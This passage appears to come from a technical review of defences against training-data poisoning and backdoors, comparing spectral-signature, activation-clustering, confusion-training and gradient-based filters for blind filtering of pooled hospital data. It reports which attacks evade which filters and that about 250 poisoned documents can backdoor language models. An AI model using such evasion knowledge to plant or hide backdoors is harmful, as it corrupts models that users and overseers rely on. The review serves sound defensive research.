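| Exclusionary reclassification | l/p below 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Relative size | Below 20% | 9 | 0 |
| Relative size | Below 35% | 10 | 2 |
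| Silhouette | Above 0.10 | 8 | 3 |
| Silhouette | Above 0.12 | 8 | 0 |
| Silhouette | Above 0.15 | 6 | 0 |
| Silhouette and relative size together | Above 0.10 and below 35% | 8 | 1 |

Exclusionary reclassification was clearly the best of the three methods, as Chen and colleagues also concluded. Its scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

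The relative-size rule barely separated poisoned classes from clean ones. The largest poisoned cluster held 29% of its class, while in two clean classes, the digit 4 and the merged 7+, the smaller cluster held 30%. Each of the three digits in 7+ would make up roughly a third of the class, so k-means may have separated one digit from the other two, though the paper doesn't say so. If that happened with scans, the rule could delete nearly all the images of one ordinary subtype.

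The same thing may explain an inconsistency in Tamang's results. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the filter flagged nothing in three of five training runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference. Each class has 5,000 images and the 35% limit allows a cluster of up to 1,750, so either number could come from a single clean class that split unevenly enough. Only the random seed differed between these runs, so a rehearsal without false alarms doesn't rule them out in the real run. The limit can also make the filter miss poison. When poison made up half the target class, the filter flagged nothing in any of five runs, probably because neither cluster was small enough.

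No silhouette threshold classifies all twenty cases correctly. Two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, while three clean ones scored 0.11, and LISA's warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

These scores seem low for clusters that match the poison so well, probably because of the whitening in step 4. Whitening makes all ten components vary equally, so even if one component separates the poison perfectly, the other nine still scatter the examples within both clusters. Assuming bell-shaped scatter, the calculated score for perfectly separated poison is about 0.18 when it makes up 15% of the class and 0.12 when it makes up 30%. A clean class cut in half would score about 0.06. Chen's measured values follow roughly the same pattern, and the 0.09 for poisoned warning signs comes from the class with the most poison.

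The recommended thresholds would then suit only ten components. With six, the same calculation gives a clean class a score of about 0.11, enough for a false alarm at the lower threshold. With 14, perfectly separated poison at 15% scores about 0.13, so the filter would miss it at the higher threshold. Anyone who changes the number of components has to set the threshold again, even if the clusters are just as good.

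Averaging silhouette scores over all the examples also gives a small poisoned cluster little weight. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) recommends averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters when their sizes differ greatly. This change would also need a new threshold.

### Looking at the clusters

Chen and colleagues intended these rules to raise an alarm that a person would then check. Besides making the mosaics of traffic signs, they averaged the images in each cluster. For one MNIST class, the clean cluster's average looked like a zero and the poisoned cluster's looked like a nine. For the film reviews, a program listed the main topic words of each cluster. The larger cluster's words included "bad" and "dull", as expected of negative reviews. The smaller cluster's words included "good", "fun" and a shortened form of "travelerthehorse", which revealed both the false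 labels and the trigger.

Blind filtering rules out all of this, including averages and word lists, because the average of a very small cluster can resemble a single patient's scan and topic words can come straight from someone's notes. The people writing the enclave program should also check what their library saves. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the function that builds the mosaics takes the raw training images and writes the results to disk by default.

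### Relabelling instead of deleting

The usual repair for a poisoned model is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues tested a faster one, which relabels those examples with their original class and continues training the existing model on them alone. On MNIST, this took 14 epochs, or passes through the relabelled data, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for retraining from scratch. If a third of the dataset was poisoned, the repair processed about 6% as many images. In a model trained with that much poison, it cut each digit's error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered images from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

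Exclusionary reclassification can supply the new labels without human help, since the most common other label points to the source class. But relabeling clean scans by mistake is worse than deleting them, because it puts wrong diagnoses into the training set, while deletion only loses data. The new label can also be less certain than the verdict of poisoning. In the poisoned speed-limit class, the new model classified none of the removed signs as speed limits, but only 45% of them as stop signs.

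### The two filters side by side

The two filters need different settings and make different kinds of mistakes.

| | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Late-layer activations and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | Last-hidden-layer activations; the relative-size rule also needs an upper limit on the poison's share of a class |
| Assumption | The poison is a minority that changes the direction of greatest variance | The poison forms a cluster of its own, smaller than the clean one |
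| Main parameters | Limit ε and multiplier 1.5 | 10 components, 2 clusters, and the threshold of the verdict rule |
| Verdict rule | Delete the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores in every class | Delete or relabel a whole cluster if its size, silhouette or reclassification score looks suspicious |
| Effect on a clean class | Always deletes 1.5ε examples | Usually deletes nothing, but a false alarm can remove 30% or more |

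The amount of clean data lost to activation clustering is harder to predict than the amount lost to the spectral-signature filter, because it depends on how each clean class happens to split, while Tran and colleagues fixed the spectral filter's number of deletions in advance. A dataset with many classes has many chances for a false alarm.

Implementations of the same filter can use different settings. For activation clustering, BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, reduces the activations with PCA, while TrojanVision uses FastICA by default. For spectral signatures, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share of poison to 33% by default and multiplies it by 1.5, which under Tran's rule would delete about half of every class. The hospitals therefore have to agree on the exact code and every setting.

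An enclave could also run both filters on one preliminary model and combine their flags. *SCRUB-FL* takes every example that either filter flags, which catches more poison but keeps the false alarms from both. Tamang tried taking only the examples that both filters flag. In one run on small chest X-rays, this caught 145 of the 235 poisoned images, while activation clustering alone had caught all of them without a false alarm.

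## How well the two filters detect newer and rarer poison

In the 2018 experiments, the attackers did not try to hide the poison from either filter. Later evaluations used a wider range of attacks, often with less poison, and the filters performed much worse. Both still remove nearly all the poison when the trigger is a plain patch. Against many other attacks, activation clustering removes nothing, and the amount the spectral-signature filter removes varies widely from run to run.

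### Twenty tests on photographs and traffic signs

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested both filters against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of the same attacks on GTSRB, a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. They ran each test three times with a ResNet18 and averaged the results. For each attack, they tried to use the least poison that would still plant a strong backdoor, because a careful attacker would do the same.

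Each cell gives the recall and then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Attack | Kind | Spectral, CIFAR-10 | Clustering, CIFAR-10 | Spectral, GTSRB | Clustering, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | – / 15.0 | – / 3.5 | – / 39.1 | – / 7.1 |
| BadNet | One trigger, false labels | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 98.0 / 38.3 | 97.0 / 7.1 |
| Blend | One trigger, false labels | 91.8 / 4.2 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 93.7 / 38.4 | 95.6 / 8.9 |
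| Trojan | One trigger, false labels | 18.0 / 4.5 | 0 / 3.5 | 97.9 / 38.3 | 98.7 / 5.8 |
| CL | Correct labels | 58.7 / 4.3 | 0 / 5.6 | not tested | not tested |
| SIG | Correct labels | 99.0 / 28.6 | 99.5 / 2.6 | 61.2 / 49.8 | 80.2 / 8.1 |
| Dynamic | Trigger varies by image | 68.0 / 4.3 | 0 / 4.8 | 91.6 / 17.8 | 86.6 / 8.1 |
| ISSBA | Trigger varies by image | 94.7 / 28.7 | 93.1 / 3.1 | not tested | not tested |
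| WaNet | Trigger varies by image | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 54.0 / 49.7 | 0 / 3.3 |
| TaCT | Designed to blend in | 25.3 / 4.4 | 0 / 4.5 | 98.7 / 25.3 | 99.5 / 9.6 |
| Adap-Patch | Designed to blend in | 1.1 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.8 | 64.7 / 25.4 | 0 / 4.1 |
| Adap-Blend | Designed to blend in | 51.6 / 4.4 | 0 / 3.6 | 43.4 / 17.9 | 0 / 6.9 |

Qi's group counted a filter as successful if it removed more than 80% of the poison. By that standard, each filter succeeded in ten of the twenty tests.

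Activation clustering tends to work well or not at all. In nine tests it removed no poison but deleted 2.8% to 6.9% of the clean images. The 65.6% average for Blend on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern, since the published mean and spread fit two runs that caught about 98% of the poison and one that caught none. The zero for Trojan on CIFAR-10 may be a misprint, because Qi's group also report that this backdoor almost disappeared after clustering and retraining.

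Deleting everything that either filter flagged would have raised the number of successes only from ten to eleven, because the spectral filter also fell short of 80% in all nine tests where clustering found nothing.

The spectral filter's false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 imply how much poison each attack used. With 150 poisoned images, Tran's rule deletes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 4.5% of the dataset, which fits the rates for eight of the eleven attacks. The rates for SIG and ISSBA fit 1,000 poisoned images, and the rate for WaNet fits about 2,500 if the program never deletes more than half of a class. By this calculation, poison made up about 3% of the target class in eight tests and roughly 17% or more in the other three. Both filters succeeded in all three tests with more poison, but in the eight with less, the spectral filter succeeded twice and clustering once.

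The close fit also implies that Qi's group gave the spectral filter the true amount of poison, which someone screening unknown data would have to guess. Even with no poison present, the filter deleted 15% of CIFAR-10 and 39% of GTSRB, where it removes its quota from each of 43 classes.

SPECTRE, the version of the spectral filter that whitens the activations first, succeeded against ten of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 but only four of nine on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. It removed nothing in four of the GTSRB tests. Testing a filter on one public dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

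A filter with high recall can still leave a working backdoor. Against Blend on the traffic signs, the spectral filter removed 93.7% of the poison and clustering removed 95.6%, but the attack still worked more than 70% of the time after retraining with either filter. Against WaNet on the same signs, the spectral filter removed only 54% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 7%. Le and colleagues found a similar mismatch in models that summarise computer programs. Across their 252 combinations of attack and filter settings, the rank correlation between recall and the filter's success in stopping the attack was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly with that success, at 0.76, but hospitals can calculate that share only in a rehearsal.

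### A 2026 test with chest X-rays

Tamang varied the amount of poison but kept the same attack, a plain white square with false labels. The tests used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 tiny training X-rays that are either normal or show pneumonia. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Dataset | Poison, share of dataset | Poison, share of target class | Clustering recall | Spectral ranking score | Best possible ranking score (calculated) |
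|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 54.5% | 77.8% |

Most of the spectral filter's apparent steady decline as the poison increases comes from the way Tamang calculated the score. The program ranks each image within its own class and then compares ranks across classes. Every clean class has its own top-ranked images, so even a perfect ranking inside the target class cannot score 100%. The last column shows the maximum possible score. On the X-rays the filter almost reached it, so it must have ranked nearly all the poison above the clean images in the target class. It fell far short only on CIFAR-10 with half the class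 poisoned.

These are the most encouraging results for the hospitals. Activation clustering also raised no false alarms on the unpoisoned X-rays in any of five runs. But a solid white square is about the easiest trigger to detect, and 28-by-28-pixel X-rays with two possible labels are much simpler than clinical scans.

### Why the separation fails

Correctly labelled poison is harder to separate because it carries only the trigger, not features of another class. Detection still depends on the amount of poison. On CIFAR-10, both filters caught at least 99% of the correctly labelled SIG poison, which made up a fifth of its class by the calculation above. CL poison made up about 3% of its class, and clustering caught none of it, while the spectral filter caught 59% on average.

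Very rare poison escapes because it barely moves the top direction and forms too small a cluster for k-means to split off.

Some attackers also design poison whose activations stay close to those of clean data. They generally do this by making the network depend less on the trigger alone, so the trigger no longer dominates the later layers. This need not weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch worked every time on an undefended model. The spectral filter removed 1.1% of its poison, and clustering removed none.

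How far poisoned and clean activations separate also depends on the network. Qi's group plotted the activations for Adap-Blend in a standard ResNet18, with 11.2 million parameters, and in a smaller ResNet20, with 270,000. The poison stood apart much more clearly in the larger network. Using a tiny preliminary model to save enclave memory could therefore make the poison harder to find.

### Confusion training

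Both filters analyse a preliminary model trained in the ordinary way and rely on the poison standing out. Qi and colleagues proposed changing the training to make it stand out. Their method, confusion training, makes a model forget how to recognise the normal classes but keep the backdoor. It requires a set of data known to be clean.

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset as usual.
2. Take a batch of images from the clean set and give each one a random wrong label. Draw new labels every time, so that the model cannot memorise them.
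3. Train the model on this batch together with a batch of suspect data, giving more weight to the wrongly labelled images. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Set aside the suspect examples that the model now fits worst, which are mostly clean. Run further rounds on the rest, where poison makes up a growing share.
5. Estimate which classes are targets. In those classes, flag every example whose label the model still predicts.

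This treatment stops the model from labelling real birds as "bird", because the random labels break the link between bird features and the word. The clean set contains no grey pixels, so the model still links the grey pixel to "bird", and a correct prediction in step 5 is therefore a sign of poison.

Confusion training removed at least 94% of the poison in all twenty tests and never deleted more than 3.5% of the clean images. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. Confusion training also worked on larger datasets with 1% poison. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs, it removed at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and deleted 0.1% of the clean images. On 600,000 records of computer programs, some of them malware, it removed at least 99.8% of the poison and deleted 3% of the clean records.

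The final rule suits blind filtering because it doesn't require an estimate of the poison fraction, but it does need a set of clean images, which is the difficulty. Qi's group used 2,000 for CIFAR-10, equal to 4% of the training set. These images needed no labels because the model from step 1 could supply them. With 250 images, recall against Adap-Patch fell from 96% to 84%, and the false-positive rate reached 21% in the worst case. The retrained models still scored above 91% on normal test images.

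The clean set must also contain no triggered images. If an attacker added any, the random labels would weaken the backdoor link along with the normal ones, and the poison could pass as clean. Setting thresholds involves working out how to obtain such a set when nobody may look at the pooled data.

The method was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi's group attribute to those networks being harder to train. It also did less well in two further tests of attacks chosen to challenge it, with recall of 87% when every class had its own target class and 84% when the trigger added no artificial mark to the image. The evidence for the method is experimental, with theory only for a simplified setting, and Qi's group expect that stronger attacks on it may follow.

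### Can any filter tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Confusion training uses the clean set as a sample of normal data, which the original filters lack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every filter needs some extra information or assumption of this kind.

Their argument starts from robust statistics, which can find corrupted points only by assuming something about the clean ones, such as that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of clean photographs. Without one, a trigger is another feature that some training images share, and a filter that uses only the data has no basis for distinguishing it from a natural one.

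In their first example, the trigger is a hat and the target class is "cat". The poisoned images are correctly labelled pictures of cats wearing hats, which could easily occur in an honest collection. In their second example, a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet collection often answers "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to an unrelated picture. The tennis ball behaves exactly like a trigger, but the model learned it from genuine images.

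Every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Both activation filters assume that poisoned and clean examples produce separable activations in the network. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that the poison makes the model worse at classifying clean examples.

Khaddaj's group prefer to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a filter would have no basis for singling out the trigger. They measure a feature's strength as g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training with k such examples. To illustrate this on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned training set, but their proposed detection method uses an approximation that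 needs less compute.

That assumption makes sense for security but may not suit a hospital. The paper gives a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a single extra picture quickly improves the model. A rare disease with an unmistakable sign on the scan would be strong in the same way, so a filter built on this assumption could delete those scans first.

The argument rules out a filter that works against every attack on every dataset, but it does not rule out useful filters. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related result, that no detector can work without some stated or implied knowledge of the adversary unless the set of possible values is very small. They add that this does not prevent detection in specific scenarios.

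The enclave can record which hospital sent each scan, which can help distinguish poison from natural features. A natural feature such as a fracture should appear in scans from many hospitals, while poison from one insider comes from a single source. This clue is imperfect, because an unusual scanner can also produce a feature found in only one hospital's scans. In an ordinary run, a person could settle many of the doubtful cases by looking, as with a plane labelled "bird". The indistinguishability argument therefore has more force in a blind run, where nobody can see the data.

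### Text generation has no classes

Both filters begin by sorting the training examples by label. That works for a model that classifies film reviews, but a model that writes text has no fixed list of labels, because the correct output for each training example is itself a piece of text.

The simplest substitute is to treat the whole dataset as one class. The program takes one activation vector per example, often from the part of the model that reads the input, and looks for outliers or clusters across the dataset. Another approach uses a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data, since a large text dataset has many natural topics.

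Pooling makes the poison rarer. The 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 made up about 3% of one class but only 0.3% of the dataset. Under the spectral lemma, merging the classes would raise the distance needed to guarantee separation from 14σ to 45σ. Differences between topics would also increase σ.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both filters on models that generate Python code from descriptions. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary description with working code that contained a security flaw. The examples had no trigger, so this was not strictly a backdoor attack, and the filters had little to detect. The spectral filter's best F1 score was 0.34, when 20% of the 1,200 training examples were poisoned. In that run it flagged about 120 examples, half of them poisoned, and so caught a quarter of the 240 poisoned examples. Because it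 flagged so few, even a perfect ranking could not have caught more than half of the poison.

Activation clustering reached an F1 score of 0.40 at best, also at 20% poison. On clean data it wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method. Semgrep, which scans code for known security flaws without a neural network, did better than both filters. Its F1 score rose from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%. An enclave could run such a scanner too, since no person has to read the code.

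Improta thought the two filters applied only to models with a separate encoder, the part that reads the input. Le and colleagues applied the spectral filter to Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model without one. They poisoned 1% of the data and tried three kinds of trigger. With the usual settings, the attack still worked 100%, 100% and 25% of the time after filtering. Better settings, which the researchers chose knowing how much poison there was, reduced the last two figures to 50% and 12.5% but left the first at 100%. In every case, more than 99.9% of the remaining training data was clean. All the attack success rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used very few examples.

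### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, as developers normally do. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

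The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on over 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Souly's group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Hospitals are more likely to fine-tune a language model than to train one from scratch, so this result is more relevant to them.

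If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed as the pool grows, a filter whose power depends on ε, the poisoned fraction, gets weaker. With k poisoned examples in a pool of N, ε = k/N, and the distance that the spectral lemma requires grows with the square root of N/k.

| Pool | Poison fraction | Distance that guarantees separation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned among 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 25% | 4.9σ |
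| 250 poisoned among 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.25% | 49σ |
| Training text of the 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | 410σ |
| Training text of the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 1,900σ |

The last two rows treat the share of text as the share of examples. In 2018 the filter worked at about half the required distance, but that margin is tiny compared with a requirement of hundreds of σ. K-means has the same problem.

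An upper limit of 250 means deleting 375 examples from a pool of 100,000, a negligible loss, and the hospitals could set the limit several times higher without losing much data. But a higher limit helps only if the poison already ranks near the top. When the top direction reflects an ordinary difference between topics, most of the extra examples deleted are clean.

Running the filter on smaller pools may help. If twelve hospitals contribute equally and all the poison comes from one of them, filtering each hospital's data separately makes the poison twelve times as concentrated in that hospital's pool and cuts the required distance by a factor of about 3.5. It would also stop the filter from singling out a hospital just because its scanner is unusual. However, each pool has fewer examples from which to estimate the top direction, and a hospital that poisons half of its own data would defeat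 the filter.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poison. They did not establish whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

### Newer filters for fine-tuning data

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions. CUBE, the filter most similar to activation clustering, trains a model on the suspect data and clusters the hidden activations, without fixing the number of clusters at two. The other two filters use each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. GraCeFul clusters the gradients, while GradSentry, the paper's new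 method, scores each one separately.

The tests covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% poison.

| Filter | Recall | F1 score | Clean examples removed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 9–48% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | about 0% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–100% | 0–10% |

Clustering activations can find poison in data for text generation, but in the worst case CUBE also deleted nearly half of the clean data. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison on one dataset, but the attack never worked on the model fine-tuned on the remaining data.

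For each example, GradSentry calculates the 16 largest singular values of the gradient of the model's output layer. In clean data, a few of these values typically dominate, which means the example pushes the model in only a few directions. Examples with more equal values score higher, and the filter treats those above a threshold as poison. The program sets this threshold without anyone inspecting examples, using the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if it finds no clear pair of peaks.

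GradSentry scores each example separately, so its results depend less on the amount of poison. Zhao and colleagues report 100% recall at every poison fraction from 1% to 90%. The average F1 score was 82% when the fraction was 5% or lower, because more of the flagged examples were clean when poison was rare. Above 50% poison, GradSentry's average F1 score was 99%, while both clustering methods fell to 50% or less. GradSentry scores the data before fine-tuning starts, so an enclave would not need the preliminary training run.

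The main tests used only poisoned answers that ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. That is a large, uniform change to the output, and GradSentry examines the output layer. Poison that changed a single word in a diagnosis might leave a much fainter trace. The tests also went no lower than a poison fraction of 1%, which is four times the fraction that 250 poisoned examples would make up in a pool of 100,000.

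Another approach is to check the fine-tuned model instead of the data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses activations to score small groups of prompts for signs of a hidden behaviour. In one experiment, the relevant group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger. An enclave could run an audit like this before releasing the final model, but the audit can't remove poisoned examples.

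## Training the preliminary model and holding its activations in enclave memory

Both filters can find only what the preliminary model has learned. If the model never learns to use the grey pixel, nothing in its activations marks the pixel as important. Training this model takes more compute than any other step, so planners will want to use less. But a preliminary model trained with less compute may miss a backdoor that the fully trained final model learns.

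### A weakly learned backdoor is hard to find

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how closely detection performance tracks the strength of the backdoor a network has learned. They trained ResNet18 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, added the trigger to clean images, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. They used the average change in the two most affected neurons as their measure of backdoor strength. Across several attacks, detectors and amounts of poison, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the detectors' ability to rank poisoned images above clean ones, so it accounted for about half of the variation in that ability.

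They then strengthened the backdoor with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method. At each step, the program looks for the small change to the model's weights that would increase the training error most, then updates the weights to reduce the error at that point. This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

One attack blended a faint pattern into 5% of the training images. The spectral-signature filter caught 32.9% of these poisoned images after ordinary training and 90.6% after sharpness-aware training, when it also deleted fewer clean images. Rescaling the activations as well, using a clean set, raised its recall to 94.6%. Together, the two changes raised activation clustering's recall from 2.3% to 98.8%.

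The new training method also raised activation clustering's false-positive rate on the same attack from 7.7% to 11.9%. Against a plain patch, activation clustering already caught 96.8% of the poison after ordinary training, and the new method's only effect was to raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 13.3%. The training method also changes the scores that thresholds depend on. For one attack, the silhouette score rose from 0.28 to 0.54, so hospitals that switch methods have to set the threshold again.

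Poison was still hard to find when it made up only 0.1% of the dataset, or 50 images. Average recall stayed below 60% even with the improved training. The attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time on average, but that is reassuring only if the final model learns the backdoor no better than the preliminary one. The filter can also miss some poison when the backdoor is fairly strong. In the 2018 run where the attack succeeded 74.2% of the time, the filter left 57 poisoned images.

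A blind run cannot test directly whether the preliminary model has learned the backdoor, because nobody knows the trigger. The enclave can instead report the share of training labels the model reproduces, since a poisoned plane image counts as an error if the model still classifies it as a plane. But 250 such images are only 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training set, so this share is weak evidence until it exceeds 99.5%. Even then, the model may have memorised the poisoned images individually without learning the trigger.

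### Stopping early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) give evidence for keeping the preliminary run short. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction for an example is from its label. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is much easier to learn than what a bird looks like. For six attacks, the average loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two passes through the data.

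Two epochs may not be enough for either filter. Li and colleagues measured loss, and a model can fit a poisoned example before the trigger dominates the layer that the filter reads. Their attacks also used 5,000 poisoned images, and the loss fell more slowly with fewer. Three attacks took longer even at a 10% poisoning rate, including the correctly labelled SIG attack. *BackdoorBench* (2024) confirms that models usually fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, but it includes some plain-patch cases in which the poisoned images' loss was no lower.

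Li and colleagues also rejected the simpler approach of dropping the activation filters and deleting whatever the model fits first. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even though the average for poisoned examples is low, and some attacks still work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. The loss on clean examples also falls as training continues. After 20 epochs, only 26% of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, although the dataset contained enough poisoned images to fill that 1%. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on the German traffic sign dataset.

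Their remedy, anti-backdoor learning, changes the training to keep the two groups apart.

1. For the first 20 epochs, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, push it back up. Clean examples hover around that value, while the poisoned ones fall so fast that they slip past it.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
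4. For the last 20 epochs, train the model to get the examples set aside wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

In the plain-patch test, all the examples set aside in step 2 were poisoned ones, on all three datasets. The method cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did less well when the trigger covered the whole image, probably because the trigger resembled a natural background. One such attack still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on the traffic signs. On data without poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

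Anti-backdoor learning suits a blind run in some ways because it needs no clean set or estimate of the poison fraction, and it produces a usable model without a separate preliminary one. But it always treats 1% of the data as poison, and in a hospital's clean data the examples a model fits fastest could be those with the most obvious disease. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later refinements, including one that removes false alarms from the isolated group in stages.

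For the two activation filters, the safe choice is to train the preliminary model for as long as the final one. Li and colleagues left out random cropping and flipping when planting their backdoors because these augmentations hinder the backdoor. Omitting them from the preliminary run could therefore help the filters, and the final model can still use them.

### A smaller model, a sample or a ready-made encoder

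A smaller preliminary model saves memory and time. For images, there is little evidence on whether it would still separate poisoned examples from clean ones. A referee of the 2018 paper by Tran and colleagues asked whether the separation would remain if the network were compressed into a much smaller one, and the published paper contains no answer.

Using a smaller preliminary model looks slightly more promising for text. Souly et al. planted the same simple backdoor with 250 documents in models of every size they tested, so a smaller model from the final model's family would probably learn it too. But they did not check whether the smaller models' activations separate poisoned documents from clean ones.

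Training on a random sample is riskier. If the full pool contains 250 poisoned documents, a 40% sample contains about 100, which was too few to plant the backdoor in those experiments. The preliminary model would then look clean even though the final model would have the backdoor.

Splitting the data by hospital avoids this, because each model is then trained on one hospital's scans alone, including all of that hospital's poison. Training a separate model for each hospital takes about as much computation as training one on the whole pool. However, each model would learn from fewer scans, and no published test of this proposal exists.

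The shortcut that takes the least compute is a ready-made encoder, a public model that turns images or text into vectors and has never seen the suspect data. It avoids the preliminary training run, but it has not learned that the grey pixel predicts "bird", so poison with correct labels should look like clean data. Poison with false labels may still stand out, because a good encoder places an image of a plane near other planes whatever its label. An encoder could therefore check for wrong labels, and it would flag accidental labelling errors along with the attack.

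Tran, Chen, Qi and Zhang all trained their networks on the poisoned data, so their detection rates don't apply to a ready-made encoder. A public model may also carry a backdoor. Training a public model further on the suspect data is a better compromise, provided that this changes the layers whose activations the filter uses, since frozen layers would give the same activations as the ready-made encoder.

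### Which layer to read

Tran's group got good results from many of the later layers, and activation clustering uses the last hidden layer. Later work suggests that the last layer can be a poor choice. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) measured how close clean and poisoned images came to the average of the target class at each layer. The poisoned images stayed farther away in the middle of the network, where the trigger had not yet taken effect, and moved close to the clean ones by the last layers, where it had. On traffic signs with a plain patch, the two groups were similar in the layer just before the classifier.

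The best layer was in the second half of the network. Jebreel and colleagues looked for it by finding the layer where a few clean examples moved furthest toward their class average from the layer before. The poison was usually most distinct in that layer or one of the two before it. A filter using all three caught 98% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the traffic signs, with false-positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. On the same datasets, activation clustering caught 97% and 25%, with false-positive rates of 32% and 12%.

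These figures come from test images sent to a finished model, so they may differ for training data. The traffic-sign test also used MobileNetV2, a compact network whose small size may have contributed to the poor clustering result.

The same thing happens with text. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in BERT, a 12-layer language model, and had it classify film reviews. At each layer, they measured the distance from each review to the nearest class of clean reviews. The table gives the chance that a poisoned review lies farther from its nearest class than a clean one does, where 50% is no better than guessing.

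| Layer | Trigger is a rare word | Trigger is a sentence | Attacker also alters the model (RIPPLES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 82% | 44% | 52% |
| 6 | 93% | 90% | 99% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 12 | 100% | 75% | 52% |

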